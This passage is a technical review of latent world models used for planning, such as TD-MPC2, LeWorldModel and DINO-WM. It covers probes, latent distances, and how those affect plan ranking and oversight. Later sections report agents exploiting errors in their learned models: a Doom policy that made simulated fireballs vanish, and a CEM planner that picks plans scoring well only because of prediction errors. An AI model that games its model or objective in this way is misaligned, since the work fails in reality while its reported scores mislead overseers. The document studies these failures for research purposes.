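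LeWorldModel, by contrast, predicted accurately but earned little reward. Trained on images, three frames at a time, it reached an LRC of 96.7% at 10 steps and a reward of only 151. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of selecting world models by prediction error, on the assumption that lower error gives better control. Here that practice would have favoured LeWorldModel over TD-MPC2. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes coordinated action over more than 30 steps, so a model can predict well over 10 steps and still be inadequate for planning the whole movement.

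Differences in training data may explain part of the gap. LeWorldModel trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions, like those in the test, and 1,000 from an expert TD-MPC2 agent. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own experience, which becomes more like skilled play as they improve. MuZero's predictions were also worst for actions it rarely chose. But training data can't explain the whole gap, because the agents that learned from the true state did well on the same random episodes.

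### Missing velocities and scrambled coordinates

The probes suggested that the image-based agents went wrong mainly on velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Across the three tasks, position errors were mostly between 0 and 7%, with little difference between agents given images and agents given true states. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were much higher for the image-based agents. In CartPole, the prediction errors were largest when the cart or pole was moving fast.

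To test whether poor velocity estimates caused the bad rollouts, the researchers trained new CartPole agents whose encoders received the true velocities along with the images. The predictor did not receive the true velocities during a rollout. TD-MPC2's velocity error fell from 11.5% to 1.9%, and its LRC at 10 steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward changed little. LeWorldModel's LRC rose from 96.7% to 99.6%, and its reward rose only from 151 to 178.

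With the true velocities, DreamerV3's LRC at 10 steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9% and its reward also fell, although Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe the velocities as having no effect on it. They suggest the problem lies in its two ways of computing an embedding. The agent had the true velocities when it processed an image but not when it predicted the future, so the two embeddings may have become harder to match.

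As a control, the researchers cut TD-MPC2's input from three images to one, which hides motion. The velocity error rose to 131%, worse than the control probe's, but the LRC at 10 steps fell only slightly, from 29.6% to 27.7%. The rough velocity estimates TD-MPC2 extracted from three images apparently contributed very little to its rollouts.

The second experiment ruled out missing information as a possible cause. The researchers replaced the images with the five numbers that describe CartPole's true state, scrambled by a fixed network of up to three layers. The scrambling was reversible, so the input always contained the full state. They reported results mainly for LeWorldModel, whose training comes closest to the first condition of faithfulness. LeWorldModel solved the task with the raw state or one layer of scrambling, but failed with two or three layers.

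Small differences in the embedding's error went with large differences in the outcome. The planner succeeded with one layer, where the probe's error for position was about 0.5%, but failed with two, where it was above 1.5%. The ordinary image-based model, with an error slightly above 1%, also failed. Like Zhou's grid-world comparison, this experiment suggests that the choice of coordinates matters while a system is still learning.

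### Why reward can hide a poor predictor

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two explanations for high reward with inaccurate rollouts, but they tested neither. The first is that training on a single task may allow shortcuts that work only for that task. The second is that the policy and value networks may contain information about what actions lead to, and so compensate for a poor predictor. P-learning makes the second explanation plausible, because it recovered accurate dynamics from fairly rough Q-values.

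Both agents can easily compensate for inaccurate predictions because they get a new observation at every step. DreamerV3 uses each new image to update its embedding, so the errors that build up over a 30-step rollout don't build up while it is acting. Those errors can still mislead the policy during training, but they do no harm if better actions still get higher scores. TD-MPC2's planner never uses predictions 10 or 30 steps ahead, but this only partly protects it from prediction errors, since the LRC results were already poor after a few steps.

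TD-MPC2's value network can also learn to compensate for prediction errors, because it trains on predicted embeddings as well as encoded ones. Suppose that after a certain action the real embedding would be 4, with a true value of 10, but the predictor always outputs 3. Training can teach the value network to return 10 when it receives 3, as long as no state with a different value has that embedding. The planner then gets the right score from a wrong prediction. An inspector who decodes the 3 into a pole angle will get the wrong angle, which won't explain why the plan scored well.

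LeWorldModel was tested without a policy or value network, so nothing could make up for its errors. Its planner usually minimizes the distance to a goal embedding. In these tests, it instead decoded each predicted embedding into positions and compared those with the goal, because this earned more reward. LeWorldModel still failed CartPole from images.

One way to test the compensation idea would be to repeat He and colleagues' MuZero experiment on TD-MPC2, with random rollouts in place of the value network and without the policy's proposals. If planning then failed, that would suggest the value network and policy had been compensating for the predictor's errors.

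All three tasks are small and deterministic, and the study covers three kinds of model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model of the environment. They do not claim that every latent world model fails this way, and they leave open what happens in random or much more complex environments.

### A second test of TD-MPC2

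Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, asked whether TD-MPC2 had learned how a pendulum moves or only memorised paths it had seen. They trained 35 models in seven configurations and fitted a linear map from the embeddings back to the observations. They scored each predicted path by its shape, allowing for differences in timing. A perfect match scored 1, and predicting no movement scored 0. They compared TD-MPC2 with a memoriser that looked up the most similar stored observation at each step and returned what had followed it.

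At 10 steps, TD-MPC2 in its baseline configuration scored 0.58 and the memoriser 0.28. TD-MPC2's advantage was statistically significant in six of the seven configurations, so memorising alone does not explain its predictions. At 25 steps, the baseline score was −0.01, and no configuration did significantly better than predicting no movement. For comparison, Francisco and colleagues also ran simulators with deliberate errors in gravity, damping and motor force. With the largest errors they tried, the simulators averaged 0.59 at 10 steps, about the same as TD-MPC2. They warn against treating this similarity as a measure of how much of the physics the model had learned.

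The researchers then edited the embedding as if the pendulum had been nudged into a different state, ran the rollout, and compared the predicted response with the simulator's response to the same nudge. A model whose prediction didn't change would have a relative error of 1. At five steps, the averages for the seven configurations ranged from 0.84 to 1.05. At 10 and 25 steps they were all above 1, reaching 2.27 in the worst case, so TD-MPC2's predicted responses were, on average, less accurate than predicting no response. These rollouts would mislead an overseer who used them to find out what would have happened if the pendulum had been moving faster. The finding depends on the linear map and the directions the researchers edited, and relevant information may lie outside both.

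In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation for long-range errors. They argue that world models tend to continue the visible pattern of motion without modelling the forces that produce it, and that the usual term "compounding error" obscures this difference. Such a model could predict smooth, believable movement but be wrong about the effect of a push.

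### What probes found in similar models

Some inspection results look more encouraging. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 codes and predicts the codes that follow. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise in stages. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and trained probes to recover the positions of the ball and paddles from the models' activations.

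In Breakout, a linear probe explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position in IRIS and 81% in DIAMOND. For the vertical position, the figures were 58% and 57%. In Pong, they were at least 95% for both models. The probes recovered Breakout's paddle position and score almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so those two results don't show what the models had learned. The ball's position is better evidence, because a linear probe on raw pixels failed to recover it.

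At one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position did worse than guessing the average, while a small neural network probe explained 91% of the variation. A researcher using only the linear probe would have concluded that the layer didn't contain the ball's position.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions found with the probes. The further the push, the more the model's predictions changed, with correlations of 0.96 or higher, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. This evidence is weak because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The experiment also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether pushing along the "ball further right" direction made IRIS predict a ball further right.

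These findings are compatible with the LRC results because Zhang's probes read activations for single frames that the game really produced, whereas LRC tests embeddings that a model has predicted over many steps without new observations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that positions were easy to recover from the current embedding even in agents whose rollouts were inaccurate. Zhang did not probe for velocity, which the image-based agents estimated poorly, and acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss what a model encodes about change over time. A successful probe therefore gives an overseer some reason to trust a model's representation of the current scene, but no reason to trust its forecasts.

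Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite work by Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) that reverse-engineers DreamerV3's memory in terms of sparse representations and functional circuits. Knowing which parts of the network store an earlier observation would help an inspector trace where a decision's inputs came from, but the inspector would still need to test separately whether the network predicts correctly from that memory.

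### Separating what matters for reward by design

CausalDreamer instead tries to make the embedding easier to interpret from the start. Jha and colleagues began with a trained world model of 350 million parameters, built like Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. They added networks that rewrite each embedding as four groups of numbers, sorted by whether the information responds to the agent's actions and whether it matters for reward. In a ball-catching game, for example, the glove's position would belong in the group that is both controllable and relevant to reward, and the sky's colour in the group that is neither.

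Only the two controllable groups receive the action as an input. The reward predictor receives only the two reward-relevant groups, so training favors keeping the information used to predict reward in those groups. All four groups together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original embedding, so this design aims to sort the information, whereas MuZero's training allows the agent to drop information that isn't necessary for its predictions.

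To check the sorting, Jha and colleagues rendered the same episodes of two tasks with two different backgrounds, changing neither the physics nor the rewards. In CausalDreamer, 79% of the resulting change in the embedding fell in the groups meant to be irrelevant to reward on one task, and 74% on the other. The remaining 21% and 26% still reached the reward-relevant groups. In the original embedding, split into four equal parts, the shares in the corresponding reward-irrelevant parts were 44% and 46%.

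Planning improved modestly, from an average score of 0.175 to 0.199 over ten familiar tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. A version of the original model with the same amount of extra training scored 0.167, so the extra training alone probably did not produce the gain. On six altered versions of those tasks, the average rose from 0.246 to 0.307. CausalDreamer did better with new backgrounds and a new object but worse on all three changed mazes. In four entirely new environments, neither model clearly beat random actions. Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task and did no significance tests.

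CausalDreamer does not yet apply this separation when it plans. It uses CEM and adds up the rewards predicted along each rollout, but a different reward head makes those predictions, and it can read all four groups. Someone who inspected only the reward-relevant groups could therefore miss information that changed the plan. The training also does not penalise reward information that ends up in the other two groups, and Jha and colleagues did not test whether any had. They suggest restricting the planner's reward head to the reward-relevant groups as a next step.

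## LeWorldModel, which plans by distance to a goal embedding

CausalDreamer is designed to gather the information that matters for reward into known parts of the embedding, but LeWorldModel has no reward head. A person gives it a picture of the result they want, the encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to that goal. Training determines which outcomes count as close by shaping the latent space, so the geometry of that space serves as a reward function.

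### A loss with two terms

LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA encodes two related observations, such as successive video frames, and learns to predict the embedding of the second from the embedding of the first. It never reconstructs an image, so it can ignore details that don't help with this prediction. TD-MPC2 trains its predictor in a similar way, but it also trains on reward.

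Training on this prediction alone tends to end in collapse, where the encoder maps every observation to the same constant. Two earlier JEPA planners avoid it at some cost: DINO-WM relies on a pretrained image encoder and keeps it frozen, and PLDM adds six further terms to its loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, needed only one further term:

‖f(z, a) − z'‖² + λ · SIGReg

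The first term is the squared error in predicting the next embedding z'. The second, SIGReg, keeps the embeddings spread out. It projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions, compares the values along each direction with a bell curve of mean zero and variance one, and averages the mismatches. If the values follow that curve in every direction, the embeddings have a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Maes and colleagues set SIGReg's weight, λ, to 0.1. Their model has 15 million parameters and an embedding of 192 numbers, and it learns from recordings of images and actions without rewards.

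In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) removed SIGReg to see how this affected the planner, which gives each plan a score (lower is better). With SIGReg, the highest score in a set of random plans was 3 to 30 times the lowest. Without it, the ratio was about 1.005, so the scores barely distinguished one plan from another. The success rate on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, fell from 49.3% to 2.0%.

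### Planning towards a picture

To score a plan, LeWorldModel rolls it out to a final predicted embedding z_H and computes

cost = ‖z_H − z_g‖²

where z_g is the embedding of the goal picture. It searches with CEM, drawing 300 action sequences per round and keeping the best 30, for up to 30 rounds in Push-T and 10 in the other tasks. Each plan covers five model steps of five actions each, and the agent carries out all 25 actions before it plans again. V-JEPA 2-AC, which *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes, plans the movements of robot arms in the same way, except that it adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones and replans after the first action.

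LeWorldModel scores a plan only by how far its last predicted embedding is from the goal embedding. A plan that brushes past a person therefore scores the same as one that keeps clear, if both end in the same place. The goal picture may also specify more than the person who supplied it intended. If a lamp is on in the picture and the encoder represents the lamp, the planner penalizes plans that leave it off. An overseer can supply a different picture, but has no weight to raise to make the system keep away from people.

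Wang and colleagues list LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T as 96%, compared with 78% for PLDM and 74% for DINO-WM. On Two-Room, where an agent has to go through a door to reach a target in the other room, LeWorldModel did worst, with 87% compared with 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM. Yet when Maes and colleagues probed the embeddings for the agent's position, LeWorldModel matched or beat PLDM on every measure. They concluded that missing information did not explain the gap and suggested that the dynamics model or the planning procedure might. The distances in the latent space are another possible cause.

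### Stretching one coordinate

The three plans from the first section show how distances can mislead a planner that has all the information it needs. Suppose the goal embedding is (2, 1), and compare the squared distances before and after a tenfold stretch of the second coordinate:

| Plan | Embedding | Squared distance to (2, 1) | Stretched embedding | Squared distance to (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
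| A | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 100 |
| B | (1, 3) | 5 | (1, 30) | 401 |
| C | (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 10) | 4 |

The planner picks A in the original space and C in the stretched one. A probe can recover the same information from both, because it can divide the second coordinate by ten. In the delivery example, C leaves people exactly as much room as the goal picture shows, but the robot has not moved the parcel.

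If the stretch is k instead of ten, the cost in the original coordinates is

(x − 2)² + k²(y − 1)²

Plan A's squared distance to the goal is then k² and plan C's is 4, so the planner switches from A to C when k exceeds 2. The factor k² is a weight on y, like an entry in the matrix Q that a control engineer writes by hand. For any linear change of coordinates M, the squared distance becomes (z − g)ᵀMᵀM(z − g), where g is the goal, so MᵀM serves as Q, with weights set by training rather than chosen by anyone.

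SIGReg would penalise a coordinate with a variance of 100, so it restrains this kind of stretch. But making the variances equal can also produce uneven weights. Suppose that in the training recordings the parcel's position varies by about 10 metres and the room the robot leaves for people varies by about 10 centimetres, and that each has its own direction in the latent space. Once both directions have a variance of one, a centimetre of room counts as much as a metre of parcel travel. The robot's priorities would then depend on how much each quantity happened to vary in the recordings.

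SIGReg also allows the latent space to bend. For example, suppose each point in a round Gaussian cloud is rotated about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. This changes the distances between points, but SIGReg does not penalise it because the cloud keeps exactly the same shape.

### A condition for ranking plans correctly

Wang and colleagues call a latent space decision-metric aligned if, for every pair of plans, the one with the lower latent cost also has the lower real cost. They derive a condition that guarantees this for a given pair. Let c_real be the distance between the true final state s_H and the goal state, and c_lat the distance between the predicted final embedding and the goal embedding. The planner squares c_lat, but squaring does not change the ranking. As before, e(s) is the embedding of state s. The derivation makes two assumptions:

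1. The predicted final embedding is within ε of the true one: ‖z_H − e(s_H)‖ ≤ ε.
2. The encoder stretches distances between states by a factor of at least μ and at most L: μ‖s − s'‖ ≤ ‖e(s) − e(s')‖ ≤ L‖s − s'‖.

By the second assumption, the true final embedding lies between μ·c_real and L·c_real from the goal embedding. Replacing it with the predicted embedding changes that distance by at most ε, so

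μ·c_real − ε ≤ c_lat ≤ L·c_real + ε

Now suppose plan i is really better than plan j, and write cᵢ and cⱼ for their real costs. Plan i's latent cost is at most L·cᵢ + ε, and plan j's is at least μ·cⱼ − ε. The planner therefore ranks the two correctly whenever

μ·cⱼ > L·cᵢ + 2ε

If the original coordinates in the three-plan example are the true state, plan A ends at a real distance of 1 from the goal and plan C at a distance of 2. Stretching y by k gives μ = 1 and L = k. With perfect predictions, the condition guarantees that A beats C as long as k is below 2, the value at which the choice switches. If k is 1.5, a prediction error of 0.25 is enough to remove the guarantee.

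The condition becomes harder to meet as CEM proceeds, because CEM keeps plans with similar predicted outcomes. Even with perfect predictions, the worse plan's real distance must be more than L/μ times the better plan's. Wang and colleagues do not estimate μ, L or ε for any trained model, and they warn that neither SIGReg nor a low training error limits these values.

Distance to the goal state can also be a poor measure of progress. In Two-Room, a plan that ends against the wall, just across from the target, may finish closer to the target in a straight line than a plan that ends in the doorway, even though the doorway leaves a shorter path to travel. The plan that ends at the wall would then score better even if the encoder reproduced the room's distances perfectly. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) notes that the usual goal-distance cost can have many such local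 minima, where every small change to a plan makes the score worse although a much better plan exists. It proposes training the encoder so that the distance between two embeddings represents the cost of getting from one state to the other.

### How much each direction counts

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, work out how much each direction in the latent space contributes to the cost. They first rotate the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, which leaves all distances unchanged. Let c be one of these coordinates, measured from its average, and let λ now stand for its variance. For two independently chosen embeddings, with values c and c', the expected contribution to the squared distance is

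E[(c − c')²] = E[c²] + E[c'²] − 2E[c]E[c'] = λ + λ − 0 = 2λ

Hu and colleagues call this quantity the direction's metric leverage. On average, a direction with variance 1 contributes a hundred times as much to the cost as one with variance 0.01. A linear probe can make up for a small variance with a large weight, but the planner's distance formula gives every direction the same weight.

They also prove that a probe can succeed perfectly while distances carry almost no information about the task. Suppose an embedding has D independent Gaussian coordinates. Of these, d hold the task state multiplied by a small number α, and the rest hold unrelated things with a variance of one. A probe recovers the state exactly by dividing by α. But the correlation between squared distances in the latent space and squared distances in the task state is only

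1 / √(1 + (D − d) / (α⁴d))

With one task coordinate, one unrelated coordinate and α = 0.1, the correlation is 0.01.

This can happen even when the task coordinates aren't faint. LeWorldModel's embedding has 192 coordinates, and Hu and colleagues describe the state of Push-T with six numbers. If six coordinates hold the task state and α = 1, so that all directions have equal variance as SIGReg intends, the formula gives a correlation of 0.18, because the other 186 coordinates dominate the distance. Hu and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.13 on that task. On Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to match a target pose described by four numbers, the formula gives 0.14 and they measured 0.18. The formula fits their other three tasks much less well, so unrelated directions are probably only part of the explanation.

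### Similar probe scores, different success rates

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes or distances better predict success. They trained several variants of LeWorldModel on Push-T for one epoch (one pass through the data). One variant had an extra head that learned to infer the action from two successive embeddings. Another, DA-LeWM, also had a head that learned which action a demonstrator took on the way to a given goal. The researchers discarded these heads after training, so all variants planned with the same distance formula.

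To measure alignment, Wang and colleagues took 30 pairs of start and goal states and drew 64 random action sequences for each. They scored every sequence with the model, ran it in the simulator, and compared the model's ranking of the sequences with the simulator's. Their metric, Plan-Real Spearman, is the average rank correlation over the 30 pairs. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

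| Variant | State probe (R²) | Action probe (R²) | Plan-Real Spearman | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| One action head | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| Action, reward and value heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The variants' probe scores, including those from a third probe for goal-directed actions, differ by at most 0.03, while their success rates range from 49.3% to 92.7%. The probe results alone would have given no reason to prefer one variant to another. The third variant is not a valid test of whether training on reward helps, because its reward and value targets used the wrong coordinates of the simulator's state.

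Plan-Real Spearman distinguishes plain LeWorldModel from the other three, but it does not explain the largest gain. DA-LeWM succeeded 29 percentage points more often than the variant with one action head, although their correlations were almost the same. The difference must come from something that does not show up in random plans.

A second test measured the correlation at different stages of the CEM search. For DA-LeWM, it was 0.54 among the first random plans, 0.25 halfway through and −0.01 among the final 30. For LeWorldModel, it was 0.40, 0.23 and 0.04. The cost can therefore steer the search away from bad plans, but it is almost no help in identifying which of the final 30 would end closest to the goal. Someone inspecting why the planner chose its final plan over the runner-up will find a difference in cost, but that difference is no evidence that the chosen plan was better. On Reacher,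 some correlation remained among the final plans, between 0.10 and 0.23 for the variants trained with SIGReg.

These results come from one training run per variant. Much of the gap in success also reflects how fast the variants learn. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% on Push-T, only 2.7 points above LeWorldModel. The ranking test needs a simulator and plans with different outcomes. In Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, most random plans never touched the block. In some sets, 63 of the 64 plans had exactly the same real cost, so Wang and colleagues reported no rank correlation for that task.

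### Training the distances directly

Hu and colleagues used a different measure of alignment, which needs neither a predictor nor a planner. They took pairs of recorded frames and computed the rank correlation between their distance in the latent space and their distance in the task state, such as the positions and angles of the objects. They then trained a variant of LeWorldModel, called SCALE, with an additional loss:

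1 − (correlation between squared latent distances and squared state distances)

Each training step applied this loss to 4,096 pairs of frames. SCALE needs the simulator's true state during training but plans from images alone. As a control, the researchers used the same state information to train a variant called Aux, in which a small network learned to predict the state from the embedding. This makes the state easy to decode without directly training the distances.

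The table gives each model's rank correlation and then its average success rate over five search budgets, which range from 9,000 rollouts per plan down to 30. The planner was iCEM, a variant of CEM. In PointMaze, the agent must move a ball through a maze.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Aux | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13; 63.9% | 0.18; 69.1% | 0.77; 68.3% | 0.70; 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18; 78.8% | 0.17; 80.0% | 0.53; 81.4% | 0.46; 73.3% |
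| Cube | 0.00; 64.3% | 0.03; 68.4% | 0.56; 70.8% | 0.46; 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41; 82.5% | 0.41; 83.3% | 0.77; 92.7% | 0.85; 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52; 80.9% | 0.52; 78.7% | 0.80; 83.4% | 0.50; 90.4% |

Cube shows most clearly that accurate decoding doesn't guarantee good distances. Linear probes explained 99% of the variation in Aux's task state on average, yet the rank correlation was 0.03. In Two-Room, success rises with alignment across the four models, which supports the idea that poor distances caused LeWorldModel's weak result there.

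On Push-T, alignment did not predict success. Aux planned about as well as SCALE despite much lower alignment. Hu and colleagues suggest that it helped that Aux recorded the block's position and angle more precisely. DINO-WM had high alignment but the lowest success rate, perhaps because its predictions were poor. Its rollout error was 0.28 times the typical squared distance between final embeddings, compared with 0.035 times for LeWorldModel. In PointMaze, DINO-WM planned best although its alignment was the lowest by a small margin.

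Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best candidate, which again depends on alignment and prediction error. The limit is too loose to reassure an overseer, because even with 300 candidates, perfect predictions and a correlation of 0.99, it still allows the chosen plan's squared distance from the goal to be about 3.5 standard deviations greater than the best candidate's.

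To separate bad distances from bad predictions, researchers can carry out a plan and compute the cost from the images actually observed afterward. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports such a test on a simulated robot arm. Even with these observed images, the competing models' costs tracked the arm's distance from its goal less closely than Slot-JEPA's did, so prediction errors alone can't explain their failures. But predictions also mattered. When the researchers changed the predictor of one competitor, V-JEPA 2.1, and kept its embeddings and cost the same, its success rate rose from 35.2% to 58.3%.

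SCALE lets people influence what the planner optimizes for by choosing which quantities count as the task state. If those quantities included the room left to people, differences in room would affect the distance. Hu and colleagues left out velocities and redundant coordinates in their main experiments. Using the full simulator state instead changed average success by at most 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons, so the choice made little difference on these tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scored plans by decoded positions instead of latent distance. A person can read and change the weights in such a score, but it can include only quantities that the decoder recovers.

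An overseer who can't see the true state can still change one thing in a scene and measure how far the embedding moves. In a similar test of how LeWorldModel responds to surprising events, Maes and colleagues abruptly moved an object to a random place or changed its colour, and measured the gap between what the model predicted and what followed. Moving an object increased the gap significantly in all three environments tested, while changing its colour had a smaller effect that was not significant. This suggests that LeWorldModel's distances depend more on position than on colour, at least for changes of the sizes tested.

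A change can harm planning even if it has little effect on prediction error. Tech Times describes results from stable-worldmodel, a testing platform that Maes and others built for such planners. One model solved Push-T in about 51% of trials under normal conditions, but in only 12% when the agent's colour was changed and 6% when the background colour was changed. The prediction errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, so a monitor that flagged only large errors would have missed many of the failures.

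### When the learned distances are faithful

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that training can produce an undistorted latent space under certain conditions. LeJEPA, the method that introduced SIGReg, pulls the embeddings of two related observations together and uses SIGReg to keep the whole set spread out. The theorem assumes that a scene depends on several independent variables, each with a Gaussian distribution, and that the embedding has one coordinate for each. From one observation to the next, each variable s changes according to

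s' = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

where the noise is also Gaussian and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive observations are. Under these conditions, the encoder that minimises the loss returns the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, however tangled the images are.

The proof works because nonlinear terms make an embedding change faster. SIGReg fixes the variance of every coordinate, so pulling successive embeddings together maximizes each coordinate's correlation from one observation to the next. With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate that is a linear function of the true variables has a correlation of 0.9. A coordinate made only of quadratic terms has a correlation of 0.81, and one made only of cubic terms 0.73. Any mixture that includes such terms has a correlation below 0.9, so training removes them. SIGReg alone would allow the spiral described earlier, but the pull between successive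 embeddings rules it out.

A rotation preserves distances, so the theorem gives μ = L = 1 in Wang and colleagues' condition when each variable is measured in units of its own spread. That leaves only the prediction error ε, which the theorem can't limit because it doesn't cover actions. The system still has to learn how actions change the embedding.

Even a faithful embedding would not give the planner the right priorities, because the distance counts all the underlying variables equally, whether they describe a person or the lighting. The planning theorem in the same paper covers only cost functions that stay the same under rotation, which excludes those that give some variables more weight than others. An overseer who wanted to give people's safety more weight would first have to find which directions represent it.

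Conversely, the paper proves that among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the method is guaranteed to recover the variables linearly. How people collect the training data therefore matters, because a robot that pursues goals visits some states far more than others.

The researchers tested this on images of the two-joint Reacher arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, with successive samples highly correlated, linear maps between the angles and the embedding had an R² of 0.95. They then used 10,000 episodes from the LeWorldModel work, recorded from a trained policy. Across seven spacings between the paired frames, the angles explained at most 50% of the variation in the embedding. At the spacing that reached 50%, probes still recovered the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78.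 An inspector could therefore read the arm's pose fairly well, even though half of the variation behind the distances was not a linear function of that pose. With consecutive frames, a probe recovered one angle with an R² of 0.71 and the other not at all.

The recorded data violated several conditions at once, so this comparison can't show which mattered most. The angles did not follow a Gaussian distribution, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. In a separate simulation that varied only the shape of the distribution, linear recovery was best for the Gaussian.

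The distortion also affected simple plans. For 30 pairs of start and goal poses, the researchers drew a straight line between the two embeddings and looked up the stored images closest to it. The arm's path through these images was statistically indistinguishable from the shortest one when the encoder was trained on Gaussian samples, but longer when it was trained on the policy's data. The test used no learned predictor and no search, so it measured only the effect of the geometry.

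Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. Developers often have goal-directed recordings instead. LeWorldModel was trained on expert demonstrations for Push-T and on data from a trained policy for Reacher. LeWorldModel still succeeded 86% of the time on Reacher, so a planner can work well on a task without meeting the theorem's conditions. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that distances in the latent space match distances in the world. An overseer who wants to rely on those distances for a new goal has to test them separately.

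## DINO-WM on the Wall task, where longer planning gives worse plans

A cost function that ranks ordinary plans well can still lead a planner to choose a bad one. The planner searches for the plan that scores best, and some plans score well only because the model mispredicts their outcomes. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2018.

### The agent that extinguished fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The reward was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained one network to encode each image as 64 numbers and another to predict the next image's encoding and whether the agent would die. They then trained the policy, a linear map with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this learned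 simulator.

In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches states unlike those in the recordings, where the model's predictions are wrong. The policy also received the simulator's internal memory as input, which made these errors easier to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

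Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random. Their predictor outputs a probability distribution over the next embedding, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulator samples from it. At a temperature of 0.10, the policy survived for 2,086 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play (210). At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the game. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent needed no clever trick to survive in the simulator. The simulator score did not reveal this problem.

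### How DINO-WM plans

A planner that searches through a world model at every decision can exploit the model's errors in the same way, without any policy training. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. Its frozen, pretrained encoder, DINOv2, divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. An embedding therefore contains 75,264 numbers, compared with 192 in LeWorldModel. If the data include the agent's position, DINO-WM adds that to the embedding. Only the predictor, which has about 19 million parameters, learns from recordings of the task. Like LeWorldModel's planner, DINO-WM's uses CEM to minimise the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal picture.

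In the Wall task, as in Two-Room, an agent has to go through a door to reach a position in the next room. The training data are 1,920 recordings of random movement, each 50 steps long. Zhou and colleagues report that DINO-WM solved 96% of 50 Wall problems.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a decoder that turns embeddings back into images. Its training doesn't affect the encoder or the predictor, which avoids the problem with the MuZero decoder. They describe the decoded predictions on Push-T as visually indistinguishable from the real frames.

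### Testing the plan after every round

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed, and genuine if it succeeds. The term "adversarial" comes from adversarial examples, such as images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them.

Tian and colleagues used the published DINO-WM model on 148 Wall problems. As in LeWorldModel's planner, CEM drew 300 action sequences per round, and each plan had five blocks of five actions, with one predicted embedding per block. After every round, they ran the current plan in the simulator from the starting position and recorded where the agent ended up.

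The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The true cost, which applies the same distance formula to the image the simulator produced at the end of each plan, rose after round 11. Both costs use the same encoder and formula, so the growing gap between them comes from the predictor.

For 122 of the 148 problems, at least one round produced a successful plan, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Tian and colleagues call this share, 52%, the planner's adversarial rate. In all 61 cases where they could compare the two plans, the final plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful plan it replaced, so CEM was correctly following its rule of preferring lower predicted cost.

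The predicted cost of a plan is its true cost plus the model's error. Suppose plan P has a true cost of 1 and the model predicts it exactly, while plan Q has a true cost of 4 that the model underestimates by 3.5. Q's predicted cost is 0.5, so CEM ranks it above P. Differences in true cost usually outweigh such errors early in the search, but those differences shrink as CEM narrows down to similar plans, so the errors have more effect on the ranking.

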